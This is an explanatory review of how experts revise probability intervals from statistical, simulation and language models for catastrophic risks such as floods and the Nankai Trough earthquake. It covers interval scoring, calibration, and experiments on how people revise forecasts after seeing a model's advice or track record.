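# How experts revise model-generated probability intervals for catastrophic risk

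## What does a model's probability interval say, and how can a revision of it be judged?

A probability interval is a range with a stated probability, called its stated level, that the true value lies inside it. A hydrologist's model might give a 90% probability that next year's worst flood will peak between 2 and 4 metres above normal. Statistical models, computer simulations and language models all produce these intervals for dangerous outcomes such as epidemics, recessions, ice loss and reactor accidents, and experts often alter the intervals before anyone acts on them. So far, researchers in only some of these fields can use outcomes to determine whether an altered interval is more reliable than the original.

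Japan's earthquake forecast for the Nankai Trough is an example of such a revision. The trough is an undersea trench about 800 kilometres long off the country's Pacific coast. A government panel, the Earthquake Research Committee, publishes the probability that it will produce an earthquake of magnitude 8 to 9 within thirty years. In January 2025 the panel put that probability at 75 to 82%, according to TerraDaily's *Japan panel says 'megaquake' probability up to 82%* (2025). Eight months later it issued a much wider range, 60 to 94.5% or higher. Adnkronos' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) attributes the change to unreliable old measurements of ground uplift and an uneven build-up of strain between the plates. The public version rounds the new range to "approximately 60-90% or higher". The panel published a second model's result, 20 to 50%, alongside it.

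JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an article from Japan's science and technology agency, explains that the panel had a better idea of how unreliable its data were, but no new signs of danger or safety. The members used their judgement to decide which data to distrust and which models to run, and did not adjust the end points by hand. They could not say which of the two models was scientifically better, and they advised officials who need a number to stress the higher one, on the principle of acting when in doubt. The wider range was still the government's figure in July 2026, according to South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026).

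Experts have good reason to revise a model's interval when they know something that its configuration leaves out, or notice that a disruption has made its fixed settings obsolete. But they also stay too close to whatever number they are shown, and they tend to give ranges that are too narrow. For this reason, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues call human judgement a double-edged sword in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*.

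### How models arrive at a range

A statistical model turns past data into a range using assumptions about how the data arose. The older Nankai calculation assumed that the more the plates slip in one earthquake, the longer the wait for the next. It derived an average wait of 88.2 years from the uplift at Murotsu Port, a harbour with records of how far the ground rose in 1707, 1854 and 1946. It used two values, 0.20 and 0.24, for how much that wait varies. The ends of the January range, 75% and 82%, appear to be the results of those two values. If so, the range had no stated level and was not, strictly speaking, a probability interval.

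The revised range is a 70% interval. According to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), the official summary of the change, the calculation now uses a spread of possible values for the uplift of 1707, with a mean of 1.83 metres and a standard deviation of 0.51. The panel's analysts ran 100,000 calculations that varied the uplift and the model's other uncertain settings, then reported the range that contains 70% of the resulting chances. JST's article for general readers unfortunately leaves out the 70%, so its readers aren't told that, even if the model is right, there is a 30% probability that the chance of an earthquake lies outside the published range.

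To get a range from a simulation ensemble, forecasters run a model, such as one of the atmosphere, many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread of the results to represent the uncertainty. A 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile of the results to the 95th, so 5% of the runs fall below it and 5% above. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) starts from this raw range and uses past hits and misses to adjust it until it contains close to 90% of outcomes. Raw ranges tend to need this adjustment because the runs differ only in what the modellers chose to vary. The spread therefore does not reflect a mistake that all the runs share, which is one form of model error.

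A user can get a probability interval from a language model in at least three ways: ask for the two end points, ask the same question many times and take percentiles of the answers, or read off the probabilities the model assigns to the possible first tokens (fragments of text) of its answer. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested the first method on small models that are now dated, using puzzles such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's 90%, 95% and 99% intervals contained the right answer 63%, 59% and 64% of the time, so asking for a higher confidence level barely changed how often the intervals were right. Intervals built from token probabilities came closer to their stated levels, at 85%, 89% and 90%. Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that such a model reasons from a slice of its own distribution and neglects the tails, which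 are the part that matters most for catastrophic risk.

### Two kinds of interval, five kinds of revision

The flood range is an interval for a quantity, while the similar-looking Nankai range is an interval for a probability. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes other intervals for quantities, which teams submit to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, an American archive of pandemic forecasts. These cover deaths and hospital admissions, at levels from 10% to 98%. After the week ends, the actual count falls either inside or outside the interval. The Nankai range can't be checked this way, because the earthquake will either happen within thirty years or not, and neither outcome is a number that could fall between 60 and 90.

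An expert can revise either kind in five basic ways. Take the flood model's interval, 2 to 4 metres at 90%, and suppose that the town's levee is 4 metres high. The last column below gives the chance of a flood above the levee that each revision implies, if the probabilities follow a bell curve. (For the skewed range, the middle value stays at 3 metres and only the upper half of the curve stretches.)

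| Revision | What the expert does | Revised interval | Implied chance of more than 4 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accepts the model's range | 2 to 4 at 90% | 5% |
| Shift | Moves both ends the same way | 3 to 5 at 90% | 50% |
| Widen | Moves the ends apart | 1 to 5 at 90% | 21% |
| Narrow | Moves the ends together | 2.5 to 3.5 at 90% | 0.05% |
| Skew | Moves one end more than the other | 2 to 5 at 90% | 21% |
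| Relabel | Keeps the ends, changes the stated level | 2 to 4 at 70% | 15% |

Relabelling triples the implied chance that the levee fails to hold, even though the interval's endpoints don't change. On a bell curve, it is equivalent to widening the 90% interval to about 1.4 to 4.6 metres. Narrowing the interval by half a metre at each end cuts the original chance of failure a hundredfold. Widening and skewing imply the same risk at the levee here, but widening also raises the chance of a harmless year below 2 metres to 21%, which an expert worried only about high water has no reason to believe.

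Real revisions combine several types of change. The Nankai panel lowered the lower end of the range by 15 percentage points, raised the upper end by at least 12.5, and stated a level for the new range. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion points out that the new range contains the old figure of about 80%, and concludes that disaster plans based on that figure remain sound. That conclusion is reasonable, but containing the old figure is not evidence that the new range is better, since a panel can make any range contain it by widening the range enough.

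### Coverage, calibration and the price of width

Intervals about quantities can be checked by counting how many contain the true value. The share that do is called coverage, and intervals are calibrated when their coverage matches their stated level, so about ninety of a hundred 90% intervals should contain the true value. Overprecision is the habit of giving intervals too narrow for their stated level. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), distinguish it from two other things called overconfidence, overrating one's own performance and ranking oneself too high among others. They cite experiments in which people's 90% intervals contained the right answer less than half the time. Other experiments study how people respond when they first see a model's forecast.

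Language models do better than that, but their intervals still contain the true answer less often than they should. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven models for 90% intervals on a thousand questions about figures that appeared in the news between September 2025 and January 2026, and let them search older articles. Coverage ranged from 61.5% to 79.1%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. Newer generations generally beat their predecessors, so those figures may understate what current models can do. More worryingly, coverage was lower for large numbers. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but most covered less than 65% of answers above 100,000, the range that includes death tolls and economic losses in a catastrophe.

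One weakness of counting hits is noise. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who issues twenty 90% intervals will score at least sixteen hits about 96% of the time, but a forecaster whose true hit rate is only 80% will also score at least sixteen more often than not. Twenty outcomes are too few to tell the two apart reliably, and many of the fields that worry people most have far fewer.

The other weakness of counting hits is that wider intervals score more of them. Qin and Andriushchenko note that a range from minus infinity to plus infinity has perfect coverage but is uninformative. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) give a less extreme example. They imagine one forecaster who knows the current state of the atmosphere and another who ignores it and issues the same long-run historical distribution every day. Both are calibrated in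 the sense that matters for counting hits, so their 90% intervals contain the outcome equally often, but the second forecaster's are about 40% wider. Gneiting and colleagues therefore ask for the sharpest, or most concentrated, forecast among those that are calibrated. An expert who doubles every range a model produces will probably improve its coverage, but whether the forecast is better also depends on how much sharpness is lost.

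### The interval score

The interval score puts the two on one scale. Write α for one minus the stated level, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Then

interval score = width + (2/α) × size of any miss

where the miss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, and is zero if the outcome lies inside. Lower is better. At 90% the multiplier is 20, and at 99% it is 200, so a forecaster who professes more certainty pays more for being wrong.

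The multiplier of twenty makes an honest 90% interval the forecaster's best choice. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the upper end by one centimetre. The width penalty will certainly rise by one centimetre, but if the flood exceeds the old upper end, the miss shrinks by one centimetre and its penalty by twenty. Raising the end therefore improves the expected score only if the forecaster believes the flood will exceed it more than one time in twenty. The forecaster does best by placing the upper end where they believe 5% of outcomes will exceed it, and the lower end where they believe 5% will fall below it. Widening the interval to look safe or narrowing it to look clever does not improve the expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

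Suppose the expert widens the flood model's 90% interval from 2 to 4 metres to 1.5 to 5 metres. If the flood peaks at 4.3 metres, the model's interval scores 2 for its width plus 20 × 0.3 for the miss, a total of 8. The expert's interval contains the peak, so it scores only its width, 3.5, which is better because lower scores are better. If the flood peaks at 3 metres, both intervals contain it, and the model's does better, with 2 against 3.5. Neither year alone shows who was right. The expert's interval scores 1.5 worse in a year with the lower flood and 4.5 better in a year with the higher one. If every flood peaked at one of these two heights, the expert's interval would have the better average score once the higher flood came more than one year in four. This is why Bracher and colleagues recommend comparing average scores over many forecasts.

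The score is in the units of the quantity being forecast, so a score in metres can't sensibly be averaged with one in deaths. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting systems, ranks systems only within each question. It asks for seven percentiles per question, which give a median and intervals at 50%, 80% and 90%, and combines their scores. Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms before scoring, so that widths and misses count as ratios. GPT-5.1 scored better on their version than the later GPT-5.4, although slightly fewer of its intervals contained the true value (74.6% against 75.3%), because it placed them more tightly around plausible values.

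### Why catastrophes resist scoring

When many outcomes are known, correcting a bad interval hardly requires an expert. Epstein and colleagues used a mechanical procedure. On 500 practice questions, they measured how far each answer lay outside the model's interval (or inside it, as a negative number), found the margin that would have captured the required share of answers, and extended both ends of every new interval by that margin. Coverage was then close to the stated level, and the average score for 90% intervals fell by about a quarter. The method has a mathematical guarantee, provided the new questions resemble the practice ones. For the Nankai Trough, the practice set consists of at least nine great earthquakes since the year 684, only three of which have uplift data, and for some of the dangers that people ask models about, there are no past outcomes to use.

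Even a long run of outcomes can miss what matters, because a 90% interval leaves the worst 5% of cases above its upper end and gives no information about how bad they are. In the flood example, if the water reaches 5 metres, the model's interval scores 22 and the expert's 3.5, a gap of 18.5. If it reaches 9 metres, they score 102 and 83.5, so the gap is the same. Above the expert's upper end, the height of the water no longer affects the gap. One such flood offsets the penalty for the expert's extra width over about twelve ordinary years, so if floods above 4 metres come once in a century, the expert's revision scores worse on average. The town may still prefer the revision, because the score measures only the interval's width and its distance from the outcome, not the damage from a breached levee.

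An interval with a higher stated level would extend further into the tail, but a single miss could then outweigh everything else in the average score. At 99.9%, a calibrated forecaster misses one year in a thousand, and the score multiplies the size of that miss by 2,000.

The choice of score also matters when the outcome falls far out in a forecast's tail. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, which they interpret as the number of hospital beds needed on a given day. The first has an average of 60 and a wide spread; the second has an average of 80 and a narrower spread. The actual number is 190, far above both averages. The first forecast does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, because its tail is fatter. The second does better on the weighted interval score, which combines scores at several levels, because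 its numbers were closer to 190. A planner who prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second. Bracher and colleagues favour the weighted interval score for such decisions, but say the harsher logarithmic score may suit cases where a single misguided forecast has severe consequences, which presumably include catastrophes.

Intervals for a probability are even harder to judge. Suppose a panel says that the yearly chance of some accident is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The chance of fifty years without an accident would be 95% at the low end and 61% at the high end, so such a record would be unsurprising either way. To learn more, an analyst has to pool records from many reactors, dams or fault lines and assume that their risks are alike. That assumption is itself a judgement, and it may not be possible to check it against the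 outcomes.

The Nankai panel's two ranges will be tested once, by whether the earthquake comes before 2055. Taking 75% and 35% as the ranges' middle values, an earthquake would favour the 60 to 90% model over the 20 to 50% model by about two to one, and no earthquake would favour the 20 to 50% model by about 2.6 to one. Either result would be weak evidence about which model was better and no evidence about the width of either range. A panel that had announced 74 to 76% would have given the earthquake the same average chance, 75%, as one that announced 60 to 90%, so whatever happens in those thirty years will fit both announcements equally well.

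## Do people widen or narrow a range after seeing a model's forecast?

Psychologists can avoid the Nankai panel's difficulty by asking about quantities whose values they already know, such as the population of Burma, and counting how many of people's ranges contain the answer. In some experiments, people draw a range, see another forecast, and revise. In others, they start with a range that somebody else drew and decide how far to trust it. People revising their own range can easily become more confident than the new forecast justifies, while those judging a supplied range do much better, at least until they have to redraw it.

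### Ranges people draw without help

In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals* (1989), Lawrence and Makridakis asked 350 MBA students for forecasts and ranges. The exercise used eighteen series of past values that differed in their trend, their random scatter, and how the graph presented them. Lawrence and Makridakis compared the answers with those of simple regression, which fits a straight line to the past values and sets the width of its range by how far they scatter around the line. The students' ranges depended heavily on the trend and too little on the scatter.

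That comparison was with a formula rather than outcomes, so it doesn't show whose ranges had better coverage. But scatter is most of the evidence a forecaster has for choosing a width. Someone who underweights it will give an erratic river nearly the same range as a steady one.

Experiments cited by Moore and Healy showed that people's ranges are also far too narrow. Haran, who reviewed such research in a dissertation on overprecision, says that 90% intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time. If errors follow a bell curve, such ranges are about 41% as wide as they should be.

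People can learn to set better ranges from feedback. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004) had participants set ranges for a number of time series, gave them feedback, and then had them set ranges for new series. The early ranges were too narrow, and the later ones were significantly better. Participants had mainly learned to judge how noisy each series was, which the MBA students got wrong, rather than simply making their ranges enormous. The feedback concerned people's own ranges, not a model's past errors. It also came quickly in the laboratory, whereas a forecaster of once-in-a-century floods would wait a long time for it.

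### How much a second forecast should narrow a range

It is reasonable to narrow a range somewhat after seeing a second forecast, because two forecasts contain more information than one. Suppose a hydrologist expects next year's worst flood to peak at 3 metres, with a 90% interval from 2 to 4. An equally accurate model then produces the same forecast and interval. How much should the hydrologist narrow the interval?

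Write s for the standard deviation of each forecast's error, which is roughly the typical size of the error. Write r for the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 if one error gives no clue to the other, and 1 if the two forecasts always go wrong together. The best combined forecast is the average of the two, and

variance of its error = (s² + s² + 2rs²) / 4 = s² × (1 + r) / 2

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the hydrologist can multiply both the standard deviation and the width of the range by √((1 + r)/2). The table gives the results, again assuming a bell curve.

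| Correlation of errors | Width multiplied by | Justified 90% interval | Implied chance of more than 4 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 2.29 to 3.71 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 2.13 to 3.87 | 2.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 2.05 to 3.95 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 to 4 | 5.0% |

High correlations are likely because experts and models tend to learn from the same records. If the river's gauge readings begin just after an exceptional flood, the hydrologist and the model will both forecast too low. A hydrologist who assumes independence when the correlation is 0.8 will draw "90%" intervals that contain the peak only 78% of the time, and will put the chance of water above a 4-metre levee at 1% when it is about 4%.

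Although the multiplier is never above 1, the hydrologist may still need to widen their range after seeing a second forecast of equal quality if their own range was too narrow. Suppose their knowledge justifies a range of 2 to 4 metres but, like the people in Haran's review, they draw one 41% as wide, from about 2.6 to 3.4. Even if the model is fully independent and agrees perfectly, the right range is now 2.3 to 3.7, which is wider than the one they drew.

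The formula also leaves out how closely the two forecasts agree. If the hydrologist knows how accurate both are, she should narrow the range by the same amount whether the model's forecast is 3 metres or 3.8, and only the centre of the range moves. Usually nobody knows the accuracies exactly, so close agreement is some evidence that both errors are small. That evidence is weaker when the correlation is higher. Two independent forecasts typically differ by 1.41 times s, but two forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 typically differ by only 0.63 times s, so they will often be close together even when both are badly wrong.

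### Agreement and confidence

Most research on advice measures how far people move their best guess towards the adviser's. By that measure, people's guesses would be more accurate if they gave advice more weight. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, argue that this measure is too narrow. They measure what they call the influence of advice by comparing the probabilities a person assigns to all possible answers before and after the advice, which captures changes in confidence as well as in the best guess.

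Over several experiments, Soll and colleagues varied the quality of the adviser and measured how closely the advice agreed with what people already thought. When a good adviser largely agreed with them, people hardly changed their best guess, so their accuracy hardly improved, but their confidence rose significantly. In the flood example, a hydrologist who keeps the forecast of 3 metres but narrows the range to 2.3 to 3.7 metres has taken no advice by the usual measure, even though the implied chance of water above the levee has dropped from 5% to 1%.

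As the formula shows, part of that extra confidence may be justified. But Soll and colleagues argue that people are typically overconfident before they receive advice, so advice that agrees with them can make their overconfidence worse. They also identify circumstances in which heeding advice improves accuracy or reduces overconfidence, so their results do not justify ignoring it.

*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* contains a similar result. People were much more likely to keep their first estimate when the advice was close to it, and they changed it more when the advice was further away. The closer the advice, the more it raised their confidence in their final answer.

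Research of this kind began with advice from other people. One large experiment suggests that agreement from a machine sometimes doesn't reassure people in the way that agreement from another person does. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* ("data-generating process"), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces each and asked for the probability that the person in each was over 21. An AI assistant then displayed a label, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. On average they moved 7 percentage points towards the label. They moved furthest when it contradicted something they had been nearly certain of. When it confirmed what they thought, many did not move at all. On average, participants who already put the chance above about 62% kept their estimate after an "Over 21" label.

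These participants did not gain the confidence from agreement that one would expect from Soll and colleagues' findings, even though a belief of 62% has plenty of room to rise. The form of the advice may explain the difference. Someone who thinks a person is 70% likely to be over 21 already agrees with the label, which gives no number that might justify going higher. Participants also varied a great deal, and only 47% individually passed the test for a point beyond which confirmation has no effect. A model's range includes numbers, so it is probably closer to the advice in Soll's experiments than to a bare label.

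### Radiologists and an AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays and state the probability that each patient had certain abnormalities. Some readings came with an AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The AI had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used only the image, and the radiologists knew this.

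Agarwal and colleagues collected readings of the same patient by the same radiologist with and without the AI to see how individual doctors changed their minds. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists read 60 patients' cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that memory would fade. In another, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' cases first without the AI and then with it.

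Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who could share the radiologists' mistakes. They also tried several other standards, including one that kept only the clear-cut cases, and found the same pattern.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its probabilities with a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, the average gap between the AI's probabilities and their own shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%, so they could make good use of new information when it came in a familiar form.

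The average effect was flat because gains and losses roughly cancelled. Seeing the AI's probability helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. It hurt when the AI was unsure, and when the radiologist had been confident without the AI's help that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine the evidence. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent, because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on that scale:

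revised log-odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × the radiologist's own log-odds

An ideal reasoner sets both b and d to 1 and counts only what the AI's prediction adds to their own reading. The radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

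A made-up case shows how these errors interact. Suppose a condition has a 50% probability beforehand, and a radiologist's own reading and the AI both put it at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two readings are independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the AI has only picked up the same shadow on the same image, the right answer is still 80%. In that second case, a radiologist who treats the AI as independent but gives its evidence half weight will arrive at 8 to 1, or 89%, which is too high even though they underweight the AI. Persuading them to trust it fully would move them to 94%, further from the right answer.

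Of these two errors, only counting shared evidence twice can make a doctor's decisions worse than they would be without the AI, because it can lead the doctor to overshoot. A doctor who only underweights the AI's prediction moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision they change is one that an ideal reasoner would have changed too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in a general model that extra information never harms a fully rational decision-maker but can harm one who misjudges how far the AI's information overlaps with their own. Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that hospitals would do best to leave most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

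Kovach and colleagues cast some doubt on the explanation. They fitted a model of the same family to their photograph experiment, and two rival models predicted people's revisions better. The log-odds model implies that people who are nearly certain revise only a little, but nearly certain participants made the largest revisions when the AI contradicted them. So it isn't settled that underweighting and double counting describe what people do in general. The radiologists still moved towards a better forecaster and got no better on average, and that finding doesn't depend on the choice of model.

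Radiologists' probabilities are not ranges for a quantity, but people can double count evidence when revising ranges too. A hydrologist does this by narrowing a range to 0.71 times its width when the shared gauge readings justify narrowing it only to 0.95 times.

### Judging a supplied range and drawing a new one

An expert who is given a range has a different task from one who produces it, and how well they do it depends on the question they answer. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, divided forty students into two groups. For each of a set of randomly chosen countries, the producers gave the smallest range that they were 50%, 75% or 100% certain contained the country's population. The judges saw these ranges without the certainty levels and gave the probability that each contained the true figure.

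The judges' probabilities exceeded the share of ranges that were correct by about ten percentage points on average, and the producers were significantly more overconfident. When the judges then drew their own ranges for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the producers had been, so their earlier advantage came from the task rather than from the people.

Hansson and colleagues think that small samples in memory explain why people judge a supplied range better than they draw their own. Asked about Burma's population, a student might recall the populations of four other Asian countries. To judge a supplied range, the student checks how many of the four fall inside it. Even with only four countries, that proportion is about right on average. To draw a range, the student uses the spread of the four figures. This range misses too often because a few remembered countries usually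 vary less than all the countries in Asia, and they may cluster in the wrong place. With four remembered cases and a bell-shaped distribution, a range that should contain half of all values contains only about 34% of them. In a computer simulation with 188 real countries and three remembered cases, ranges that should always have contained the answer did so only about half the time.

On this account, the students fail to allow for how little they remember, but they don't process it in a biased way. This also implies a limit on how useful a judge can be. Hansson and colleagues note that the difference between the tasks would disappear if judges recalled exactly the same countries as the producers, and they suggest that partial overlap is why the judges were still somewhat overconfident. Similarly, an expert who learned from the same records as a model will tend to find the model's range convincing,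 because nearly everything the expert remembers lies inside it.

The same three psychologists ran two experiments for *Subjective probability intervals* (2004). People were overconfident when they produced ranges, but the overconfidence almost vanished when they judged the probability that the same ranges were correct. The psychologists also reduced overconfidence with a procedure that adjusts a range in response to the probabilities people give for it, so people don't have to set its ends themselves. Haran's dissertation uses a related method, in which people give a probability for each of a series of consecutive bins covering all possible values. This reduces overprecision and sometimes eliminates it.

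These results favour asking experts to relabel a model's range before asking them to redraw it. If a panel relabels the flood model's 90% interval as a 70% one, an analyst can use a bell curve, as before, to find the equivalent wider 90% interval without anyone on the panel choosing an end point. The bell curve is the weak point because the panel has judged that 30% of the probability lies outside the range, but not how far outside, which matters more for a catastrophe.

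The students judged ranges from other students and did not know what level the producers had intended. A real panel, by contrast, usually sees "90%" printed next to the model's range, and members may stay close to that number, as they do with other numbers they have seen. Hiding the stated level until members have given their own would be safer. Seeing a range may also change how far people follow the forecast inside it, though Gaertig and Simmons (2023) describe earlier research as mixed on whether a range makes people follow an adviser more or less.

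### Picking up a machine's level of certainty

Repeated exposure to a machine may affect people's confidence in general, not just in a single forecast. The evidence comes from probabilities for yes-or-no questions rather than intervals, so it bears only indirectly on how wide people make their ranges.

In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people guessed from details such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered forty questions alone, forty with an AI and forty alone again, and stated their confidence each time. On the questions people answered with the AI, it was right 80% of the time and its average stated confidence was 80.4%. Participants were right about 64% of the time when working alone.

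While participants worked with the AI, their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's average confidence, and it stayed closer after the AI was removed. The AI's role, whether adviser, partner or decision-maker under human supervision, made no significant difference. Immediate feedback on who had been right weakened the effect. The shift was harmful for most participants because, during the shared questions, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI. Moving towards the AI's level therefore widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. More confident participants had been slightly more accurate before working with the AI, but that relationship disappeared afterwards.

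Among people who had the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration more often kept a wrong answer when the AI's was right. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra confidence led people to rely more on their own judgement. If so, people had picked up the AI's confidence without its accuracy, and that confidence made them more likely to reject its advice.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that most participants started out less confident than the AI, so any general rise in confidence would look much like alignment with it. Some participants who started above the AI's level became less confident, which counts against that explanation. But the study had no comparison group working without the AI to show how confidence would have changed anyway. The lasting effect was also measured within a session of about half an hour. In the radiology experiment, which tested something narrower, an AI prediction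 from an earlier session no longer moved the radiologists' probabilities towards it two or more weeks later.

If people copy a machine's level of certainty, a cautious machine might make them more cautious. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes a test of this with 300 novices, who estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They practised on 100 images with the right answers, then saw an AI's predictions alongside their own, and then judged 120 images without help. The AI was right 94% of the time, and three groups saw its predictions in different forms. The first saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it had learned from human judgements. The second saw probabilities that the researchers had corrected to match its accuracy, most of them close to 0 or 100%. The third saw only its yes-or-no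 answers.

Only the people who saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, on a scale where zero is perfect, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while the error in the other groups hardly changed. All three groups became about three percentage points more accurate, so the better calibration did not come from classifying cancer cells more accurately. At the start, nearly half of all answers were within ten percentage points of 0 or 100%, but the share fell below 40% among people who saw the overcautious probabilities. They seem mostly to have become less certain overall, rather than learned which cells were hard to classify, and they were still too certain at the end.

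Contrary to what Li and colleagues' results might suggest, the highly certain display did not make people worse, perhaps because these novices were already giving such extreme answers. If the cautious display's effect carries over to ranges, experts who practise with ranges that are somewhat too wide might later draw better ones unaided. But those same ranges would mislead anyone deciding now how high to build a levee, because they would overstate the uncertainty of the model's forecast.

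## What changes when experts know the model's track record?

Suppose the hydrologist learns that eight of the flood model's last ten 90% intervals contained the year's peak. That is one fewer than expected, so the intervals might be too narrow. But this is only weak evidence, because the probability of exactly eight hits in ten is 0.19 if the model's true coverage is 90% and 0.23 if it is 70%.

The calculation treats each year as independent. There are 45 ways to place two misses among ten years, so the first figure is 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² and the second is 45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3². Dividing the second by the first gives the strength of the evidence, here about 1.2 to one in favour of 70%. The table shows the same calculation for other records.

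| Intervals that held, out of 10 | Probability if coverage is 90% | Probability if coverage is 70% | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 12 to 1 for 90% |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 3.2 to 1 for 90% |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 1.2 to 1 for 70% |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 4.6 to 1 for 70% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 18 to 1 for 70% |

A hydrologist who first thought the two figures equally likely should, after eight hits in ten, put the chance that coverage is 70% at 55%. One who knew that three in four similar models had 70% coverage should raise that chance from 75% to 78%. The starting estimate affects the result far more than the ten outcomes do, so the history of similar models can be better evidence than the model's own short record.

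A longer record would distinguish 90% coverage from 70%. If the true coverage is 90%, it takes about 26 outcomes on average before the evidence favours 90% over 70% by twenty to one. A yearly flood forecast would take about 26 years to produce that many outcomes. At the Nankai Trough's recorded rate, 26 great earthquakes would take nearly 4,000 years. Language models are easier to test because a researcher can ask one a thousand questions, but good coverage on everyday questions doesn't guarantee good coverage on catastrophes.

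Quiet years are also weak evidence, and they favour a model that understates the danger. If a model gives a 1% yearly chance of water above the levee and the real chance is 3%, there is still a 74% chance of a decade without such a flood. That decade would be 1.2 times as likely under the model's estimate as under the real chance, so it would count slightly in the model's favour.

One large miss can outweigh a long record of hits. If a model's forecast follows a bell curve with a 90% interval from 2 to 4 metres, the chance of a flood of 6 metres or more is less than one in two million. A single such flood would be strong evidence against the model, but experts would have that evidence only after the disaster.

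An expert who learns of a short record should usually change a range very little unless the record includes a miss of that size. In experiments, people react to short records more strongly than that, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

### Watching a model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, participants and a statistical model used the same application details, such as test scores and work experience, to predict past MBA students' percentile rank among their classmates. One group first saw the model's forecasts for fifteen students next to the true results. A second group made their own forecasts and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten new students.

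People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Seeing their own results did not significantly put people off their own forecasts, even though those forecasts had larger errors than the model's. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Confidence in their own forecasts hardly differed between the groups. Dietvorst and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for this reluctance to use a better algorithm.

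The model's record did look poor. Its forecasts missed by about 23 percentiles on average, and always answering "50" would have missed by about 25 if the students' results were spread evenly. But the participants' own forecasts missed by about 27, so they would have earned more by choosing the model. They were reasonable to notice its mistakes, but they should have held their own forecasts to the same standard.

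Fifteen outcomes were also few enough to mislead people. Of the 90 participants who saw both records in the first experiment, 29 did not see the model beat them, so their evidence did not favour it. Misleading samples can't explain the whole effect, because the other 61 were also less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

In two further experiments, the model outperformed people by a much wider margin. Participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only the people who had seen it perform better, the drop was significant in the larger experiment (1,036 participants) but not in the smaller one (410).

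The same thing happened when people chose between the model and a stranger, so pride in one's own forecasts isn't the only cause. Pride may add to it, though, since people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. When people were equally confident in both forecasters, most chose the human.

### Trusting a machine before seeing it fail

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them revise. Half read that the estimate came from other people, and they moved 30% of the way towards it on average. The other half read that it came from an algorithm, and they moved 45%. The true weight was 164 pounds, so moving further made the guesses better. The algorithm label had a similar effect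 when people forecast the chart positions of songs and guessed who would find whom attractive.

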